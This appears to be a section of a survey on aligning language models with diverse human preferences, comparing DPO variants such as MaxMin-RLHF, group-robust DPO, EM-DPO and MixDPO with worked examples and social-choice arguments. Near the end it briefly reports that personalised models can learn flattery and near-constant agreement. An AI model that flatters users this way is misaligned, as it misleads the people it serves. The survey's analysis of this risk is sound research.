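A developer may also have to decide whose preferences to record when human labels are expensive. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a dataset in which a language model guesses each person's preferences from a profile, and people correct only some of the guesses. Their method picks the corrections one at a time. The value of correcting a guess about person $i$ is approximately proportional to

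$$s\,w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

Here $s$ is the guess's expected squared error, which three other models estimate. The developer assigns each person a priority $w_i$, and $U_i$ measures how accurate that person's labels already are. At $\rho=1$, only the expected error and the assigned priority matter. A lower $\rho$ gives more weight to people whose labels are less accurate. With $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the values used in the experiments, someone at 77% accuracy on this measure gets about 26% more weight than someone at 82%.

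They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on the resulting labels. Correcting 20% of the labels gave 75% to 86% of the improvement in average prediction quality that correcting all of them would give. Correcting the guesses the model was least certain about gave only 40% to 49%.

The method's success seems to come mostly from finding wrong guesses. Changing the priorities clearly affected whose labels improved, but it changed each measure of prediction quality after training by at most 0.13 percentage points in the two collections where Ding and colleagues tested this. The "people" were synthetic personas whose preferences the dataset already contained, so the experiment doesn't show how well the error estimates would work for real annotators. The model also receives each person's profile, so it learns to serve individuals separately and doesn't have to combine their preferences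 in one policy.

### The costs of knowing who answered

Many datasets lack the records these methods need. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that about 115 people labelled Anthropic's dialogue data, but the released files don't show who labelled what. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes a vote dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes by 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even votes linked to the same user may not count as repeats, because someone may want short answers for one task and detailed ones for another. Community Alignment is better suited because it has a median of 67 comparisons per annotator. Zhang and colleagues also told its annotators to rely on their own opinions rather than a set of rules. Shared rules would hide the differences these methods are meant to find.

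Collecting such data is more expensive, because getting labels from every type of annotator multiplies the number of judgements by the number of types. Recruiting enough members of a small group may be slow. A long record of someone's choices on political or religious questions also raises privacy concerns, especially alongside their age, religion and employment. Sana and colleagues used only de-identified raters, but still warn that demographic data can be misused.

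Linking an annotator's labels doesn't require demographic data, however. A random number for each annotator is enough for Shirali and colleagues' correction. Response times might make even that number unnecessary. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that anonymous choices, together with the time each one took, can identify the population's average preference. The proof assumes that people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. It also assumes that the threshold is the same for everyone, because otherwise a cautious annotator with a strong preference could look like a hasty one with a weak preference.

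Demographic labels are also a poor substitute for knowing people's preferences. Sana and colleagues call quotas imperfect proxies for values, and they apply their own quotas to each characteristic separately, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and of older people but very few older women. Members of a fully represented group can also disagree with each other, and anonymous labels can then hide the group's average preference. Adding more members doesn't correct this, but recording which labels came from the same person provides information that could. If a developer can record only one thing about annotators, a random identifier for each person is therefore a better choice than a demographic category.

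## Can a changed DPO serve many groups, and by what rule?

A developer who knows what each group wants still has to decide between them when their wishes conflict. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 3, 0 and 2 for 80% of people, and 0, 3 and 2 for the other 20%. The majority likes A best, the minority likes B best, and both groups like C fairly well. The first three rows of the table show what different rules would do without a KL penalty. The last row shows ordinary DPO with unlimited labels, when the dataset compares every pair equally often and the reference model gives each answer equal probability.

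| Rule | Answers given | Majority's average reward | Minority's average reward | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Always A | 3.0 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Always C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Each group's favourite in proportion to its size | A 80%, B 20% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | A 97%, C 3% | 2.97 | 0.06 | 2.39 |

DPO roughly follows the first of these rules. Researchers have changed it to follow one of the others or to give different people different answers.

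### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, adopt the second rule, which social choice theorists call egalitarian. They first argue that one reward function can't serve diverse groups. If rewards are linear in fixed features, let $\phi^*$ be the weights of a single reward fitted to everyone's labels and $\phi_u^*$ the weights of group $u$'s own reward. They prove that

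$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population and $D$ limits the size of the feature vectors. With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between their preference probabilities. The bound is four times as high for a group of 20% as for one of 80%. From this they derive a lower bound on how much a group loses compared with a policy trained for it alone.

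But when groups want different things, any single policy must disappoint someone. In the example above, always answering C gives each group 1 less than its favourite would. Using several rewards lets the developer choose how to divide this loss among the groups, but the theorem doesn't show that it would remove the loss.

MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

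The method begins with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the models converge. To train the policy, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and uses PPO to update the policy towards that group's reward. This is a form of RLHF rather than a changed DPO, so it needs a reward model for each group and new answers from the policy throughout training.

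In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority (80%) who wanted positive reviews and a minority (20%) who wanted short ones. Training with a single reward made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. The case was easy because neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating users with opposing preferences. The table shows results for one pair of groups. Accuracy is how often the single reward model predicted a group's choices, and the win rates are against the original Tulu2-7B.

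| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At a ratio of 2 to 1, the single reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from equal numbers of people in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where it gained eight points for one group and lost nothing for the other. But the test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt counts for two points.

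Group-robust DPO avoids the reward models. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the developer knows which group each comparison came from, and minimise the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Each group has a weight $\alpha_g$. At each step, the algorithm draws one comparison and multiplies its group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell N/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that comparison, $\eta$ is a step size and $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons belong to the group. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and makes a DPO update scaled by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for drawing less often from small groups. If one group's average loss stays at 0.7 and another's at 0.5, then with $\eta=0.01$ the first group's weight grows to about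 seven times the second's over 1,000 steps. The method adds only one number per group to ordinary DPO.

Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently, but this works only if the user's group is known. A flexible enough model could then fit every group exactly, whatever the weights. Similarly, they prove that the worst-group version of the RLHF objective has the same optimal policy as the ordinary one. The weights therefore matter only when the model is too small, or the training too short, to fit every group well.

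If the prompt doesn't name the group, the same objective can leave the reference model's bias in place. Suppose one group chooses A over B 90% of the time and the other chooses B over A 90% of the time. If A's implicit reward is higher than B's, the second group's loss exceeds $\ln 2$, and if it is lower, the first group's does. The worst loss is therefore smallest when the two rewards are equal, whatever the groups' sizes. The policy then gives A and B in the same proportions as the reference model, so if the reference answered A 95% of the time, the group that prefers B gains nothing.

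A group can also have a high loss because its members disagree with each other. If they split 60 to 40, the loss is at least 0.67 even when the model predicts the split perfectly, compared with 0.20 for a group that splits 95 to 5. The algorithm gives the less consistent group more weight even if the model already fits it well.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the IPO loss instead of DPO's. Compared with ordinary IPO, it lowered the highest loss of any country and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. The preferred answer in each comparison was the country's most common one, so the training data left out minority views within each country. The method therefore helps keep one group's preferences from overriding another's, but it does not protect minorities within a group. Ramesh and colleagues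 add that it offers little advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, and that protecting the worst-off group may lower average performance.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues used to test three-way choices, needs to know which labels came from the same person but not which group the person belongs to. It starts with $K$ copies of the SFT model, one for each type of annotator it hopes to find. The first of two alternating steps estimates the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $k$:

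$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{s_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l} s_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

where $s_k$ is the type's estimated share of the population and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that policy $k$ gives to the person's $j$-th choice. The second step retrains every policy with DPO on all the comparisons, weighting each person's by $\gamma_{i,k}$, and updates the shares.

Suppose two types of people are equally common, and each of one person's choices has a probability of 0.7 under the first type's policy and 0.4 under the second's. After one choice, the probability that the person belongs to the first type is 64%. After five such choices, it is 94%. Training therefore mixes the types when there are few labels per person.

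EM-DPO produces several policies, which is enough if the developer can tell which type a new user belongs to. If not, a second algorithm, MinMax-DPO, combines them into one. It minimises the worst group's regret, which is the reward the group loses by not having its own policy $\pi_k$:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}[r_k(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_k(x,y)]$$

The method uses the implicit reward of $\pi_k$ in place of $r_k$, so it needs no separate reward models. In the example with three answers, if the model always gives A, the majority loses nothing and the minority loses 3. If it always gives C, each group loses 1. MinMax-DPO's rule would therefore choose C.

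Solving this exactly would require sampling from the new policy throughout training with all $K$ policies in memory. Chidambaram and colleagues use a less demanding approximation. It runs weighted DPO on a few batches of stored comparisons, measures each type's regret, and gives more weight to people who probably belong to the types with the most regret. It still requires training all the separate policies first.

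### Letting the strength of preference vary

*MixDPO* keeps a single policy and needs no groups. Ordinary DPO assumes that the same difference in log-probability ratios always corresponds to the same preference strength, fixed by $\beta$. MixDPO instead draws $\beta$ from a probability distribution, whose shape it learns during training, and averages the predicted preference over it:

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

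With a log-normal distribution, training estimates the average from 16 random draws at each update. With a gamma distribution, a formula gives it exactly.

The paper reports that MixDPO outperformed DPO by 11.2 points in aggregate performance on Pythia-2.8B. On PRISM, MixDPO raised the average log-probability margin between preferred and rejected answers across demographic groups, without lowering the overall average. The paper presents this as evidence that MixDPO better preserves the groups' preferences.

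The loss itself could have widened these margins. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO matches this share with $\Delta\approx 22$. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, its average is still 0.1, but matching the same 90% takes $\Delta\approx 69$. MixDPO also doesn't prevent the majority's answer from taking over. If 60% prefer A and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the policy trained with these two values of $\beta$ would answer A 98.5% of the time, compared with 98.3% under DPO. MixDPO uses one distribution of $\beta$ for the whole dataset, so it learns how much preference strength varies but not who feels strongly.

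### Conditioning on the user or the request

A model that receives information about its user doesn't need a single ranking of answers for users who disagree. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a few of each person's earlier comparisons to infer a hidden variable, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The same answer can then receive different rewards for different people, without labels for the groups they belong to.

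*A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) instead infers a hidden intent from the prompt. The system splits the prompt into smaller questions, retrieves related text from Wikipedia, discards statements that fail a fact check, and predicts the intent from what remains. The policy receives this intent along with the prompt. The loss also includes a bonus when the preferred answer resembles the intent more than the rejected one does. Both answers are already fixed, so this bonus can't by itself change what the policy writes. Any change in behaviour has to come from adding the intent to the policy's input.

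Wang and colleagues report win-rate gains of up to 24.8 points for A-IPO on a benchmark they created. But if two people with different views type the same prompt, A-IPO infers the same intent for both. It can adapt only to what the prompt reveals about a person, and many prompts about contested questions reveal nothing about the person's views.

Information about the user isn't always available, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*. Their method trains a single policy to give varied answers, using stored answers and the votes people gave them. Each stored answer $a$ contributes

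$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\big[\eta(a)-\log\pi(a)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote the stored answers and $\eta(a)$ is the feedback score. The fraction corrects for how often the old policy wrote the answer, and the logarithm rewards variety. If $\pi$ were an ordinary probability, the best policy would be proportional to $e^{\eta(a)}$. Huang and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens to make long and short answers comparable, so this is only approximately true.

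The scale of the scores then matters a great deal. If two answers have 10 and 7 votes, using the raw counts as scores gives the first answer 95% of their combined probability. Using the logarithms of the counts gives it 59%, which is its share of the votes. The method also depends on coverage, because the fraction can only correct for answers that the old policy sometimes wrote.

### An outside test

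*BA-DPO* (September 2026) tests a group-robust version of DPO, and EM-DPO combined with MinMax-DPO, on a different problem. Its own method removes biases that annotators share. If annotator $k$ tends to favour answers with some attribute, such as length, the method adds a bias term $\theta_k$ to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the usual difference in implicit rewards, and $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. If $\theta_k=1$ and only the preferred answer has the attribute, the comparison's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.27 because the bias explains part of the label. If only the rejected answer has it, the weight rises to 0.73.

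To create known biases, the researchers signed each answer in UltraFeedback with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, in three classes of 20, labelled the pairs. All three classes favoured women's names. Two also favoured names common among Black Americans, while the third had the opposite racial preference. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-0.5B signed with each kind of name after training, and how much of DPO's shift away from the reference each method removed.

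| Method | Women's names | Shift removed | Black-coded names | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | – | 52% | – |
| DPO | 96% | – | 99% | – |
| Group-robust DPO | 93% | 8% | 94% | 11% |
| EM-DPO and MinMax-DPO | 92% | 9% | 70% | 61% |
| BA-DPO, one bias term per attribute | 55% | 89% | 61% | 81% |

Neither method for handling disagreement was designed to remove a bias that every group shares, so it is unsurprising that both failed on women's names. The other attribute is more informative, because a third of the annotators disagreed with the rest, yet DPO chose the majority's names 99% of the time. If the compared answers had differed only in this attribute, minimising the worst class's loss without group labels should have brought the rate back to about 52%. But each class's loss also depended on the quality of the answers and the gender of the names, so the weights probably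 responded little to this disagreement.

EM-DPO failed to find the three classes of annotators, instead putting 54 to 58 of the 60 into one type. Its 61% improvement came from averaging in a policy with the opposite bias and varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±33 points. It also took five times as many training steps as any other method, so the researchers ran it only on the smallest model. They wrote their own versions of both methods, and the originals might have done better.

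BA-DPO estimated each annotator's bias accurately, but it doesn't offer a way to represent minorities, because the policy doesn't know who is asking and so can't use the differences between annotators. The developer also can't tell from the labels whether everyone is biased towards an attribute or the attribute makes answers better. The developer has to declare which attributes count as biases and how often they should appear, and someone else might consider a preference for the same attribute legitimate.

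### Is the worst-off group well defined?

Shirali and colleagues object to the max-min rule because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If we add 3 to all of the minority's rewards in the example, A, B and C become worth 3, 6 and 5 to its members, but their choices stay the same. The lower of the two groups' rewards is now 3 for A and 2 for C, so the max-min rule switches from C to A. The average reward rises by 0.6 for every answer, so the ranking by average reward doesn't change.

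They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) rank answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. This rules out max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities. Among weighted sums, they favour the one that counts everyone equally, because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

The objection applies directly to MaxMin-RLHF. The algorithm finds the worst-off group by comparing average rewards across different reward models, but a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. Unless the developer fixes the zero points in some meaningful way, which group counts as worst off may depend on how the reward models were initialized.

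MinMax-DPO avoids this problem because regret is a difference between two rewards of the same group. Adding a constant to the minority's rewards leaves its regret unchanged, and C still wins. However, regret also depends on which other answers are possible. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is worth 6 to the minority and −20 to the majority. The rule would never choose D, but including D raises the minority's regret at C from 1 to 4. B, with a regret of 3 for each group, becomes the best choice. Borda count also judges an answer against the alternatives, which is why Shirali and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. They say this is also why Borda count depends on the dataset.

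A developer could also measure each group's gain over the reference policy. This removes the arbitrary constant, and D wouldn't matter if the reference policy never produced it. But if the reference policy always answers A, moving to C counts as a loss for the majority, so the rule keeps A and the minority has to accept it.

Defenders of worst-group rules appeal to fairness. Chakraborty and colleagues want a model that doesn't favour the majority, and the average rule gives 20% of people in the example their worst answer every time. If fairness requires comparing how well off different groups are, the lack of a natural zero point is a reason to collect more information, such as ratings of whether an answer is acceptable at all, rather than to dismiss the comparison as meaningless. Chidambaram and colleagues also cite Conitzer and colleagues (2024), who argue that social choice theory should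 guide how RLHF combines preferences. That field has many rules besides the average, each with its own principles.

The proportional rule uses only each group's size and favourite answer, so the zero point and scale of the rewards don't matter. It also limits what a group can gain by exaggerating. If the minority acted as though B were worth 15, B would have the highest average reward, at 3.0 compared with 2.4 for A, but under the proportional rule B would still be chosen only 20% of the time. However, the rule never chooses C, which both groups like, and one time in five it gives majority users an answer they dislike.

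Shirali and colleagues' theorem shows which rules comparisons alone can support, but it doesn't settle this policy question. A developer who wants a rule that comparisons can't support has to say where the additional information comes from. Keeping ordinary DPO is also a choice of rule, because DPO's loss is already one of An and Du's implicit rules.

### When people should get the same answer

Giving each group its own policy would produce A for the majority and B for the minority. Everyone would get an average reward of 3, which no single policy can match. On matters of taste, such as length or tone, there seems to be little reason to make people share one answer.

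Shirali and colleagues argue that one policy for everyone may still be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. For example, the right dose of a medicine doesn't depend on what the patient would like to hear. Safety also affects people other than the user, so the preferences of someone asking for help with a weapon are a poor guide to whether the model should comply.

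Personalisation can also lead to flattery, because a model trained on someone's choices learns what they like to read, including agreement. Sharpening can make this worse by turning a mild preference for agreement into near-constant agreement. Separate policies stop the majority's preferences from overriding the minority's, but each person's stronger preferences can still override their weaker ones.

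Stereotyping is a risk whenever a model infers who its user is or what they want. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and they fault DPO for missing the cultural context. But a name is weak evidence of what someone drinks, and in a medical question a wrong guess could hide the real cause. Letting people state their own preferences would avoid some of these guesses.

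People who only get answers that suit them may also see less of what others think. Huang and colleagues point to research on recommender systems suggesting that aiming for diversity as well as relevance can reduce such filter bubbles. A personalised model could adapt its style to each user but present everyone with the same range of views on contested questions. The developer would still need a rule for combining preferences to choose that range.
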